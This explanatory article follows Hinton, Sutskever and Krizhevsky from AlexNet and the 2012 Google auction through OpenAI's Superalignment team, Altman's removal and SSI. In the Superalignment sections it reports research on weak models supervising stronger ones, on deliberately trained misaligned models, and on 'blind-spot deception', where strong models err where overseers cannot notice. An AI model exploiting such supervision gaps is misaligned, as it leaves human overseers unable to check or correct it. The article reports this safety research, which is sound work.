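# From DNNresearch to AI risk: the later paths of Hinton, Sutskever and Krizhevsky

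## What did Google buy from the three founders, and where did Krizhevsky go afterwards?

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, founded the Canadian company DNNresearch in 2012 with two of his graduate students, Ilya Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky. The company had no product, but Google bought it within months for $44 million to get the three researchers and their recent work on AlexNet, a program that recognised objects in photographs far better than earlier systems. All three founders went to work for Google. Sutskever left in 2015 to co-found OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, and in 2024 he co-founded a second company with the stated aim of building safe superintelligence. Hinton left in 2023 and has since become one of the best-known people warning that AI could threaten humanity. Krizhevsky worked on photographs, robots and self-driving cars at Google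 until he left in 2017, and then largely dropped out of public view.

### Neural networks and some terms

The "DNN" in DNNresearch stands for deep neural network. A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting many numbers, called weights, that connect simple units. Each unit adds up the signals from other units, each multiplied by the weight on its connection, and passes the total on if it is large enough. Hinton likes to explain this in terms of votes. In a 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, his example of "a little bit of learning" was one unit giving another 2.5 votes for switching on, up from 2.4. "Deep" means that the units sit in several layers, each feeding the next, so that in an image network the early layers can respond to edges and patches of colour and the later ones to something like a wheel or an ear.

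Training is the search for good weights. The trainer gives the network a photograph that a person has labelled "leopard", compares the network's answer with the label, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. If *E* is the error and *w* is one of the weights, the step is *w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*E*/∂*w*, where *η* is a small number that sets the size of the shift. Backpropagation is the standard way to calculate these shifts, starting from the error at the output layer and working back towards the input. Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams rediscovered the method and published it in 1986 (Hsu, 2025, *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*). After millions of steps, the network may be very good at recognising leopards, though nobody has written down a rule for doing so. What it has learned is stored in the weights, which even the people who built it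 find hard to interpret.

Much of what Sutskever and Hinton later did and said concerns superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future.

### AlexNet

AlexNet was designed to name the main object in a photograph. It was tested on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li began planning in 2006 and finished in 2009. Li's team gathered the pictures from the web and paid gig workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk to label them. From 2010 she ran a yearly contest on part of the collection, with about 1.2 million training pictures in 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses for each test picture, and the organisers counted an error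 only if none of them was right. The best entries improved only slightly in the first two years.

Sutskever thought neural networks would keep improving with more data, and ImageNet was far larger than any dataset used in image recognition before. Krizhevsky had written very fast code for training networks on GPUs, the graphics chips in gaming computers, which can do many multiplications at once. "I realized that his code was capable of solving ImageNet," Sutskever told the news site Quartz, which interviewed Krizhevsky in 2018. Hinton resisted at first because the network would depend on labels from people, and he preferred methods that find categories without labels. He came round enough to advise the project.

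Krizhevsky trained the network on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house. It took him about six months to match the best existing results and another six to reach the ones the team submitted. The computer had two NVIDIA GTX 580s, consumer graphics cards with three gigabytes of memory each. The network had about 60 million adjustable weights in eight layers and would not fit on one card, so he put half of the units on each and connected the halves only at certain layers. One training run took five or six days.

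*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) reports a winning error rate of 15.3 percent, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up, a gap of just under 11 percentage points (Quartz gives 10.8). The team got the 15.3 percent by averaging the answers of seven networks, so it slightly overstates the basic design's accuracy. A single network got about 18 percent wrong in the team's own checks, which would still have won easily.

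AlexNet used existing techniques. In 2011 DanNet, a network that Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland had also trained on GPUs, won four image-recognition contests, but these used smaller sets of pictures and, by Hsu's account, did not change the field. AlexNet did, though not instantly. When Krizhevsky presented the work in Florence in October 2012, veteran researchers in the audience were unconvinced, while Yann LeCun, a former postdoctoral researcher under Hinton, called it a turning point. Neural networks went from appearing in almost none of the leading computer vision papers before AlexNet to almost all of them afterwards. Hinton told interviewers from the University of Edinburgh in 2024 that this was how "the dam broke". He credited Sutskever with the idea and added, "Alex made it work, and I got the Nobel Prize," when he spoke to Hsu after winning the 2024 prize in physics.

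### The auction

Offers arrived within weeks of the contest. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times investigation that drew on documents from the auction, gives the fullest account of what followed. Baidu, the Chinese internet company, made the first offer, $12 million for the three to join it in Beijing. Hinton turned it down, but it made him wonder how much the group could sell for. He consulted lawyers and people who knew about acquisitions, then planned to have the companies bid against one another.

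The founders incorporated DNNresearch, a company with nothing to sell, to get acquisition money instead of salary money, since "one's 10 times bigger than the other", according to *Hinton & Jeff Dean*, TeamDay's unsigned summary of a talk in which Hinton told the story again. He was speaking with Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, in a public conversation in December 2025 at NeurIPS, the field's largest research conference. *Geoffrey Hinton and Jeff Dean in Conversation*, the moderator's own post (Jacobs, 2025), lists the auction among the subjects they covered, but the unsigned summary is the only source for Hinton's words.

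They held the auction in December 2012 during that year's edition of the same conference, at a casino resort on Lake Tahoe. Hinton recalled that each new bid had to beat the last by a million dollars. The bidders were Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind, then a small London laboratory that wanted to build a machine as generally capable as a person. DeepMind soon dropped out. The others raised the price to $20 million and then $25 million. Microsoft quit as it passed $30 million, came back at $37 million and quit again. Baidu and Google kept bidding, through $42 million and $43 million, until the three founders stopped the auction at $44 million.

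According to Metz and colleagues, the founders stopped the auction at $44 million, while the bids were still rising, because they wanted to work for Google. That was already more than three and a half times Baidu's original offer, and nobody knows how much higher Baidu would have gone.

Hinton already knew Google when he chose it. Jacobs mentions his time there as a "64-year-old intern" under Dean, which must have been before he joined the company for good, since he turned 65 in December 2012. Google had also already used his group's research. In 2009 two other students of his, George Dahl and Abdel-rahman Mohamed, had shown that a neural network could beat the existing technology at one stage of speech recognition, and by 2012 Google had built the method into Android phones. According to TeamDay, Research in Motion, the Canadian maker of the BlackBerry, had turned down the same kind of technology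 when Hinton offered it for free. When the sale became public, Hinton said he had chosen Google for its people. He wrote that he was "betting on Google's team to be the epicenter of future breakthroughs", in a post that the news agency AFP quoted in *Google buys machine learning startup* (2013). That explanation fits with his having turned away higher bids, though a public post about a new employer is bound to be warm.

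The University of Toronto announced the deal on 12 March 2013 in *U of T neural networks start-up acquired by Google*. Hinton would divide his time between the university and Google, working from Google's Toronto office and spending several months a year at its headquarters in California. Google would support his graduate students, who kept the academic freedom to choose what they worked on. It had also recently given his research group $600,000. Google did not disclose the purchase price or specify what the new team would do, though AFP's reporter pointed to the obvious uses in searching by voice and by photograph. Hinton wanted to "see what we can do with very large-scale computation".

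Google therefore got two full-time researchers, a third working half-time, and the rights to AlexNet. The auction also affected DeepMind, one of the losing bidders. Its head, Demis Hassabis, had always told his staff that it would remain independent, because he believed that was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. Metz and colleagues write that he concluded he had to sell once he saw what large companies would pay for three researchers. He and his co-founders insisted that the buyer accept a ban on military use and an independent ethics board, and they sold to Google for $650 million.

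### Krizhevsky at Google and after

Krizhevsky moved to California with Sutskever. At Google his name became attached to the network more or less by accident. Before the sale, the company had asked an intern, Wojciech Zaremba, to rebuild the network from the published paper, and since Google had a custom of naming networks after their makers, people there called the copy WojNet. After Google bought the original, they called it AlexNet. (Zaremba later went to OpenAI, where he ran the robotics group.)

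Krizhevsky worked first on Google Photos and then on the company's self-driving cars. His first paper from these years addresses how to divide one network among several chips, a problem left over from his bedroom computer. One way is to give each chip a full copy of the network and different pictures to process, but the chips must then keep exchanging corrections to the weights. Another is to give each chip a part of the network and have them all process the same pictures, but they must then keep exchanging the signals that pass between the parts.

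In *One weird trick for parallelizing convolutional neural networks* (2014), Krizhevsky spread the training of a network like AlexNet across several GPUs by handling its early and late layers differently. The early, convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture, do over 90 percent of the arithmetic but hold only about 5 percent of the weights, so he copied them to every GPU. In the last few layers, every unit connects to every unit in the layer before. These layers hold nearly all of the weights but do little of the arithmetic, so he divided them among the GPUs. Training took about 16 hours on eight GPUs, compared with about 98 on one, and the error rate rose by less than a percentage point. The paper is very practical, which fits Sutskever's description of him in Quartz as "an engineer at heart".

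The next project moved from recognising objects to picking them up. In *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning and Large-Scale Data Collection* (2016), Sergey Levine, Peter Pastor, Krizhevsky and Deirdre Quillen used between six and fourteen robot arms to grasp household objects from bins. The arms made more than 800,000 attempts over about two months. After each attempt, the robot checked whether it was holding anything and the result became the label, so people did not have to label the examples by hand as they had for ImageNet. The team used these attempts to train a network to estimate, from a camera image, the chance that a proposed gripper movement would end in a successful grasp.

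To pick something up, the robot scored a batch of possible movements, began the best one, looked again and repeated this until it closed the gripper. In one set of tests, where it had to remove objects from a bin one after another, this method failed on about 18 percent of attempts. A version that looked only once, before reaching, failed on about 34 percent. Much of the gain therefore came from correcting the movement on the way. However, the arms were all of one type and worked over similar bins, so the tests do not show how well the skill would carry over to a different robot or a cluttered kitchen.

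Krizhevsky's work on cars appeared last. In *ChauffeurNet*, Mayank Bansal, Krizhevsky and Abhijit Ogale (2018) tried to teach a network to drive by copying human drivers. Other software first turned the sensor data into a simple map seen from above, showing the road, the traffic lights, the intended route and the other vehicles. The network used this map, rather than raw camera images, to predict where the car should go over the next few seconds. The training data contained about 30 million examples, equal to some 60 days of continuous driving.

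Copying alone was not enough, even with that much data. Good drivers hardly ever drift out of their lane or come within inches of a parked car, so a network that learns only from them has no examples of how to recover. A small mistake puts it in a situation unlike anything in its training, where it tends to make a bigger one. The team made up the missing examples by taking real stretches of driving and shifting the car off its path, so that the network had to learn to steer back. Some of the altered stretches ended in collisions or ran off the road. The team also penalized the network for hitting things or leaving the road, as well as for departing from what the human driver did.

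In simulation, the network that had only copied people often failed to get round a parked car, while the version with all the additions usually succeeded. The team then ran that version on a real car, but acknowledged that it could not yet fully compete with the conventional planning software that self-driving cars used. This work concerned everyday engineering safety, such as not hitting a parked car, and has no direct bearing on existential risk. But it exposed a general problem: a system can copy good behaviour well and still go wrong in conditions that its examples never covered.

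Krizhevsky left Google in September 2017, more than a year before *ChauffeurNet* came out. He had been there for about four and a half years, and told Quartz he left because he had lost interest in the work. He then became technical adviser to Dessa, a start-up formerly called Deeplearni.ng, which built AI systems for other businesses. It had developed a system for Scotiabank, a large Canadian bank, to spot sooner which customers might fall behind on their payments. Krizhevsky was to advise on new techniques and help research them. Dessa planned to double its staff to 80 during 2018.

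His later career is harder to follow. *Alex Krizhevsky*, a profile in the StartupIntros investor directory, lists him as a venture partner at Two Bear Capital, but the profile is unsigned and is weak evidence that he currently holds the post.

The Quartz interview was Krizhevsky's first with the press. In it he called AI "sort of the end goal of computer science", reasoning that computer science is about automating things and AI is about automating everything. He did not mention AI risk, but the interview was short and about his career, so it is not enough to tell whether he worries about it.

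In 2020 Hansen Hsu, a curator at the Computer History Museum in California, asked Krizhevsky whether the museum could publish the original source code of AlexNet. Krizhevsky could not give permission himself, because Google had acquired the rights with the company. He put Hsu in touch with Hinton, who was still at Google and found the right team there. Negotiations took five years. Part of the work was deciding which code to publish, because there had been many versions of AlexNet and much of the code online under that name was other people's reconstruction from the paper. The museum released the 2012 version on 20 March 2025, free for anyone to read, and Hsu thanked Krizhevsky for helping to clarify the history.

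## Why did Sutskever leave Google, and what did he try to do about safety at OpenAI?

Sutskever spent less than three years at Google. His main result there, a new way for neural networks to translate, came out about a year before he left to help found OpenAI.

### Sequence-to-sequence learning

AlexNet took in images of one fixed size and assigned them labels from a fixed list. Sentences vary in length, and a translation may differ from the original in both word count and word order. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014), Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le handled this by joining two networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads an English sentence one word at a time, updating a list of 8,000 numbers that represents the whole sentence by the end. The decoder starts from those numbers and writes the French translation one word at a time, taking into account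 the words it has already written, until it produces an end-of-sentence marker.

If *v* is the encoder's list of numbers and *y*₁, *y*₂, … *y*ₙ are the French words, the probability of the whole translation is *p*(*y*₁ | *v*) × *p*(*y*₂ | *v*, *y*₁) × … × *p*(*y*ₙ | *v*, *y*₁, … *y*ₙ₋₁). Training adjusts the weights of both networks to make human translations as probable as possible. The team trained on 12 million pairs of sentences, which took about ten days on eight GPUs.

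When the researchers fed in the English words in reverse order, a single network's score rose from 25.9 to 30.6 on BLEU, a scale up to 100 that measures how closely a translation's wording matches a human one. They couldn't fully explain the improvement, but thought it helped that the first English words were now next to the first French ones.

Five networks working together scored 34.8 on a translation test. A conventional system, which assembled translations from stored phrases, scored 33.3, and the best system scored 37.0. The networks came close to the best score with almost no built-in knowledge of language. ChatGPT also writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text, though it uses a newer type of network.

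### Recruitment to OpenAI

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued it in 2024 for abandoning its non-profit mission, and the case made many of the founders' emails public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them. The first dates from May 2015, when Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, told Musk that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". By 20 November Altman planned to put Sutskever on the new laboratory's board, alongside himself and Musk.

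Google tried to keep Sutskever. On 11 December, Altman heard that DeepMind, which Google had bought after the DNNresearch auction, was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers". Musk asked whether Sutskever had given a solid yes. Altman replied that Sutskever was "committed committed" and had just given his word, and they announced OpenAI that afternoon. Two months later Greg Brockman, another co-founder, was trying to hire someone else from Google and worried that it would offer "the numbers they threw at Ilya".

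Sutskever testified in May 2026 that he had turned down $6 million a year at Google, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). OpenAI had first offered its founding staff $175,000 and added $100,000 the day after the launch. Brockman listed Sutskever as a special case without giving his pay, but Musk admitted in his draft of the launch announcement that the pay was low compared with what others would offer.

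Musk and Altman meant OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Musk testified at the trial that OpenAI grew out of an argument with Larry Page, Google's co-founder, who had called him a "specieist" for putting humanity's survival above that of AI. Musk was trying to win a lawsuit when he testified, but his earlier emails are consistent with his account. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news". The fight over Sutskever was also a big reason Musk and Page stopped being friends, according to Fortune (2023).

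Sutskever's own reasons are less clear. He gave up a lot of money to join OpenAI, so he probably believed in the project. He was also thinking about dangerous AI within weeks of joining. In January 2016 he discussed a "hard takeoff", in which an AI suddenly becomes far more capable, and argued that OpenAI should share less of its science as it got closer to building such a system. However, his published emails from those first months contain no complaint about safety at Google. In them he also argued that ideas mattered more than big computers. By July 2017 he was telling colleagues, in an email that OpenAI later published, that they would need to "exponentially increase" spending on hardware every year. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's founders had by then realised that a non-profit could not raise enough money to build advanced AI, and they discussed adding a for-profit arm.

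### Superalignment

Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist when it released ChatGPT in late 2022. The next summer he made aligning superintelligence his main research focus. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which he wrote with Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment, announced a team the two would lead. They thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction, and they admitted nobody knew how to control it.

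They worried about the standard way of training chatbots, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the chatbot then trains to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. If a superintelligent system wrote a million lines of complicated code, people could not reliably judge whether it was safe to run.

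OpenAI planned to have AI do most of the alignment research. The team would first build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human, then run it on vast amounts of computing power to work out how to align more capable systems. To trust it, they would need ways to train it on tasks that people cannot easily check, such as having AI systems help evaluate other AI systems. They would also search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the network. To test their methods, they would deliberately train some misaligned models and see whether the methods detected them.

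The team set itself a four-year deadline, which Leike put at mid-2027 in the podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (AXRP, 2023). OpenAI promised to use "20% of the compute we've secured to date" on the problem over those four years, meaning computing power it had bought or reserved. It said it would consider the problem solved only when it could also convince other researchers that it was.

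### Weak-to-strong generalization

The team's best-known paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, appeared in December 2023. No superhuman AI existed for people to supervise, so Collin Burns, Pavel Izmailov and colleagues, including Leike and Sutskever, studied a version of the problem in which a weak model supervised a strong one.

Each experiment had three steps:

1. The researchers trained a small model on a task using correct answers. Its accuracy is the weak performance. They then had it label new examples, and it made plenty of mistakes.
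2. They trained a much larger model on those flawed labels and measured its accuracy against the correct answers.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to see how well it could do with good supervision. This is the ceiling.

The largest model was GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. The smallest were "GPT-2-level", meaning small relatives of GPT-4 roughly comparable to GPT-2, a model from 2019.

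The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (accuracy of the strong model trained on weak labels − weak accuracy) / (ceiling − weak accuracy)

Suppose the weak model gets 60 percent of questions right and the strong model gets 80 percent when trained on correct labels. If the strong model gets 74 percent when trained on the weak model's labels, it has recovered 70 percent of the gap, and the PGR is (74 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.7. A PGR of 0 means the strong model did no better than the weak one.

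A large model has already learned a great deal from reading text, so it may need the teacher's labels only to find out which task it should be doing. This could explain how a student can beat the teacher whose answers it is learning to copy. The researchers hoped that people could draw out what a superhuman model knows in the same way, without knowing it themselves.

The students did beat their teachers in almost every setting, but by very different amounts.

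| Task | Gap recovered by simple training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for trusting its own confident answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, but sometimes over 40% when teacher and student were close in size | Going up through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Extra training on the text of the answers, without the preferences |

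The biggest improvement came on the language questions. The researchers added a term to the training objective that made the student more confident in its own predictions, even where the teacher disagreed. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical PGR from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. It helped little or not at all when the two models were close in size.

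The last row of the table is the most worrying, because predicting people's preferences is what a reward model does. Extra training on the answers raised the PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points. The researchers got it to 30 or 40 percent only by also stopping the training at the best moment, which they found using correct labels that nobody supervising a superhuman model would have. They concluded that the usual training from human feedback would probably work poorly on superhuman models without new methods.

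The paper also uses AlexNet as a weak teacher. The researchers used its labels to train newer vision models that had already learned from unlabeled pictures, and these models did much better than AlexNet.

Burns and colleagues gave two reasons their results could be too optimistic. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so they may copy human mistakes more readily than GPT-4 copied a small model's. GPT-4's training data also included a lot of human writing that probably covered many of the test questions in some form, whereas superhuman knowledge may be harder to draw out because no one has written it down. None of the methods worked on every task, and the researchers presented them as proofs of concept rather than methods to deploy.

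Later researchers have mostly asked when and why the effect occurs. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) sorts earlier explanations into three kinds. The student may have more capacity than the teacher, its training may discourage it more strongly from fitting every label, or training may end before it learns the teacher's errors. Burns and colleagues had already seen signs of the third. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell during training.

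Two other papers from 2026 give reasons for caution. *Trust Functions* notes that students with weak teachers still tend to do worse than models trained on correct labels, and that confidently wrong labels can ruin training when the new examples differ from the old ones. Its remedy is to learn which of the teacher's labels to trust. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* measures how often a strong model is confidently wrong on questions where its weak teacher is unsure. The paper calls this "blind-spot deception", though the measure only counts errors and cannot show intent to deceive. Such errors matter because they occur where a human supervisor would be least able to notice them.

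### The removal of Sam Altman

By the time the paper came out, Sutskever had stopped working with the team. On 17 November 2023, he and three other members of OpenAI's board fired Altman, its chief executive, but Altman returned within five days.

The best evidence about Sutskever's part in Altman's removal is his sworn testimony in Musk's lawsuit, given in October 2025. *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* reproduces part of it. He had been considering the removal for at least a year, but thought it impossible while most of the board was friendly with Altman. After several directors left, he took his concerns to the three independent members, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who asked him for evidence.

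Sutskever sent the directors a 52-page memo. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. A lawyer asked Sutskever what action he had thought appropriate, and he answered, "Termination." He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions with the directors "disappear".

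Questioning by OpenAI's lawyer exposed a serious weakness in the memo. Most or all of its screenshots and several of its stories about other people came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Sutskever had not checked those stories with the people concerned. In one section he accused Altman of lying to Murati about a colleague's view on whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, should go through an internal safety review. He never asked the colleague, and admitted in the deposition that he had not really known whether Altman supported or opposed the review. He said the episode had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He also called the board's process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

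The accusations may still have been true. Toner testified that the board had acted on a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's "honesty and candor" and his resistance to oversight, according to Fortune (2026), though she also said that Sutskever's approach to her was a starting point for the decision. Murati testified that Altman had undermined her and had not always told the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Toner and Murati, two of the people closest to the events, therefore stood by the main charge under oath, but they and Sutskever had drawn on one another's accounts.

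Sutskever expected the staff not to feel strongly either way, but they revolted. The executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and Toner replied that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. The board also heard a proposal for Anthropic, a rival company founded by former OpenAI staff, to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about it, and the talks soon ended.

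On 20 November he wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions, and he joined a threat to quit unless the board resigned, as Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*. He seems to have changed his mind about the consequences more than about Altman. When asked in the deposition whether destroying the company would have served its mission, he said his answer at that point was "definitely" no. In court in May 2026 he again confirmed his written claims that Altman lied, and called Altman's conduct "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI (AI as generally capable as people). Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) also reported that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, so he had little financial reason to damage the company.

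Altman testified the next day that there had been "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News). He also criticised how the directors had removed him. When Musk's lawyer asked whether he had misled people in business, he replied, "I do not think so" (DW).

OpenAI's new board had hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 the company announced that the firm had attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and had found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI had commissioned the review itself and published only a summary, but the finding about the cause fits Sutskever's memo quite well. The memo was mostly about honesty and management, although people often describe the firing as a fight over AI safety. Safety was involved because Sutskever did not trust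 Altman to lead a company trying to build safe AGI.

### Departure and the compute pledge

Sutskever lost his board seat and never returned to work at OpenAI, though he did not formally leave until May 2024. In his farewell post on May 14, he wrote that he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial" under Altman and the other leaders (Fortune (2024)). This is hard to reconcile with the memo, and a public farewell to colleagues is weaker evidence of his views than sworn testimony. He explained in the deposition that he had "a big new vision" better suited to a new company, which became Safe Superintelligence.

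Leike resigned the same week and was much blunter. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough compute for its research. OpenAI then closed the team, ten months into its planned four years, and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise of compute for the Superalignment team depends partly on what it had promised. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024), by Jeremy Kahn, cites about six anonymous people familiar with the team. They agreed that the team never got close to 20 percent, and said that managers routinely refused its requests for more GPUs. Five of them thought the problem got worse after the fight over Altman, when the team lost Sutskever, the only leader with enough influence to argue for its share. The other said the problem had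 existed from the start.

One of Kahn's sources added that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or very little at first and most of it in the last year. If it meant the last of these, OpenAI had not yet broken its word when it closed the team. In its original announcement, OpenAI had also promised the compute for work on aligning superintelligence and said it expected other teams to contribute, so it could in principle have counted their work as well. But it did not make that argument to Kahn or answer his questions. It was also odd for OpenAI to refuse the requests of a team it had called its chief research bet on the problem.

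Altman and Brockman responded by thanking Leike and promising to keep strengthening their safety work to match each new model. They put more weight on testing the models they were developing than on theories about how to control much more powerful ones later. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that in November 2026 they wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future. They also called on AI companies to agree on limits to superintelligence's capabilities, but did not propose where the first limit should be or who would enforce it.

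## What is Sutskever's company SSI doing, and what is known about its approach to safety?

On 19 June 2024, five weeks after leaving OpenAI, Sutskever announced a new company, Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI). Fortune reported that his co-founders were Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, a former AI executive at Apple. SSI keeps its research secret, so most of what outsiders know comes from a one-page founding statement, a long interview with Sutskever and news about its investors.

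### The straight shot

On its website, Safe Superintelligence called itself a "straight-shot" laboratory with one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence. A straight shot means releasing nothing before that product, so SSI would not sell a chatbot or a series of gradually better models as OpenAI does. The founders expected this to spare them product cycles and short-term commercial pressure. Sutskever later argued that companies in the market have to join a "rat race" that forces them to make difficult trade-offs.

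The founders treated safety and capability as technical problems to solve together. They planned to make AI more capable as quickly as they could while keeping safety "always" ahead. By "safe", Sutskever meant something like nuclear safety, where the aim is to prevent a catastrophe, rather than keeping a chatbot from giving offensive answers. The founders did not explain how they would measure whether safety was ahead, or what result would make them stop. The nuclear comparison is a little awkward, because outside regulators inspect nuclear plants and the founders' statement mentions no similar role for outsiders at SSI.

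### Funding, Meta's offer and a new chief executive

SSI raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a valuation of about $5 billion. In spring 2025 it raised another $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion, although it still had no product for sale. Most of the known investors were venture capital firms, such as Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital. Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* reported in April 2025, citing one person familiar with the matter, that Alphabet and Nvidia had also invested. Alphabet is the parent company of Google, which had bought DNNresearch, so it was apparently backing Sutskever for a second time.

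Meta, the owner of Facebook, then tried to buy SSI. Sutskever confirmed this in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and the transcript, *Ilya Sutskever*, is the main source for his recent views. He said that Meta made its offer while SSI was raising money at the $32 billion valuation, and that he refused but Gross "in some sense said yes". Gross, then SSI's chief executive, left for Meta's new superintelligence laboratory in July 2025, and Sutskever took over his job.

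Patel asked why a co-founder would leave if SSI was making breakthroughs. Sutskever answered that the move had given Gross a lot of money he could use soon, and that nobody else from SSI had joined Meta. This reasonably explains the departure, but it is not evidence that the research was going well. As in the 2012 auction, a large firm wanted to buy a company without a product, presumably for its people and their ideas, but this time Sutskever did not sell.

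### The Nvidia deal

On 27 July 2026 NVIDIA (2026) announced a "substantial investment" in SSI and a long-term partnership. SSI would get Vera Rubin systems, Nvidia's newest AI computers, and help Nvidia improve its current and future machines. Dina reported in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026) that SSI expected to have ten times as much computing power within a year. Before the deal, SSI had mainly used Google's AI chips, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

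Neither company said how much Nvidia invested. Bloomberg put it at "multiple billions of dollars", according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). Many outlets reported $5 billion, but they disagree about the source of that figure. Verdict credits Bloomberg, while the Taiwanese site TechNews, in *傳輝達砸 50 億美元，投資 OpenAI 共同創辦人新創公司* (2026), credits Reuters and its unnamed sources. SSI's total funding is also a bit unclear. Sutskever put it at $3 billion in November 2025. SiliconANGLE put it at more than $7 billion on the day of the Nvidia deal, without saying whether that included Nvidia's investment.

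Nvidia said it invested after "rare access" to SSI's closely guarded research. This is the closest thing to a public outside review of SSI, but Nvidia was an investor with chips to sell, and it did not describe what it saw. Sutskever said SSI now had research "worthy of scaling up". He described its subject only as "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions", as quoted by The Decoder.

### Why models learn less well than people

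Sutskever told Patel more about the problem SSI is working on, but not about its solution. He thinks that today's models generalize "dramatically worse than people", meaning that they are much worse at applying what they have learned to new situations. His example was a coding assistant that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, apologizes, and then brings back the first while fixing the second. He found it hard to understand how the same models could do so well on difficult tests.

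Part of his explanation concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and its weights are adjusted according to a score. He suspects that developers often choose tasks that resemble the tests they want to do well on. He described two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Sutskever and Patel both expected the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thought that models were like the first, but to a greater degree.

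People also need much less practice than AI models. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, without anyone scoring each action. Sutskever thinks this is possible because people have a good value function, an internal estimate of how well things are going before the final result is known. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that their position is worse. A model trained in the simplest way may take thousands of steps before it gets a score, and it learns nothing until then.

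He suggested that emotions are part of this estimate in people. He had read about a man who lost his emotions after brain damage and could still solve puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks. But he did not think a value function was the whole answer. He said a model can learn the same things without one, just more slowly.

Sutskever accepted that evolution gave people a head start in sight and movement, which our ancestors needed for millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming well, and these are far too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them, so he concluded that people must have a better way of learning. The argument is decent but not conclusive, since people may do mathematics with abilities that evolved for something else. He also admitted that neurons might do more computation than researchers assume, which would make human learning harder to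 copy. He said he had many opinions about how to copy it but could not discuss them freely.

### From scaling back to research

If the problem is how models learn, training bigger ones the same way may not fix it. Sutskever called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. During the age of scaling, companies found that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, got reliably better with more data, more computing power and larger networks. They liked scaling because it was a low-risk way to spend money, while research might find nothing. But the supply of text is finite, and Sutskever did not believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He therefore expected a return to research, "just with big computers".

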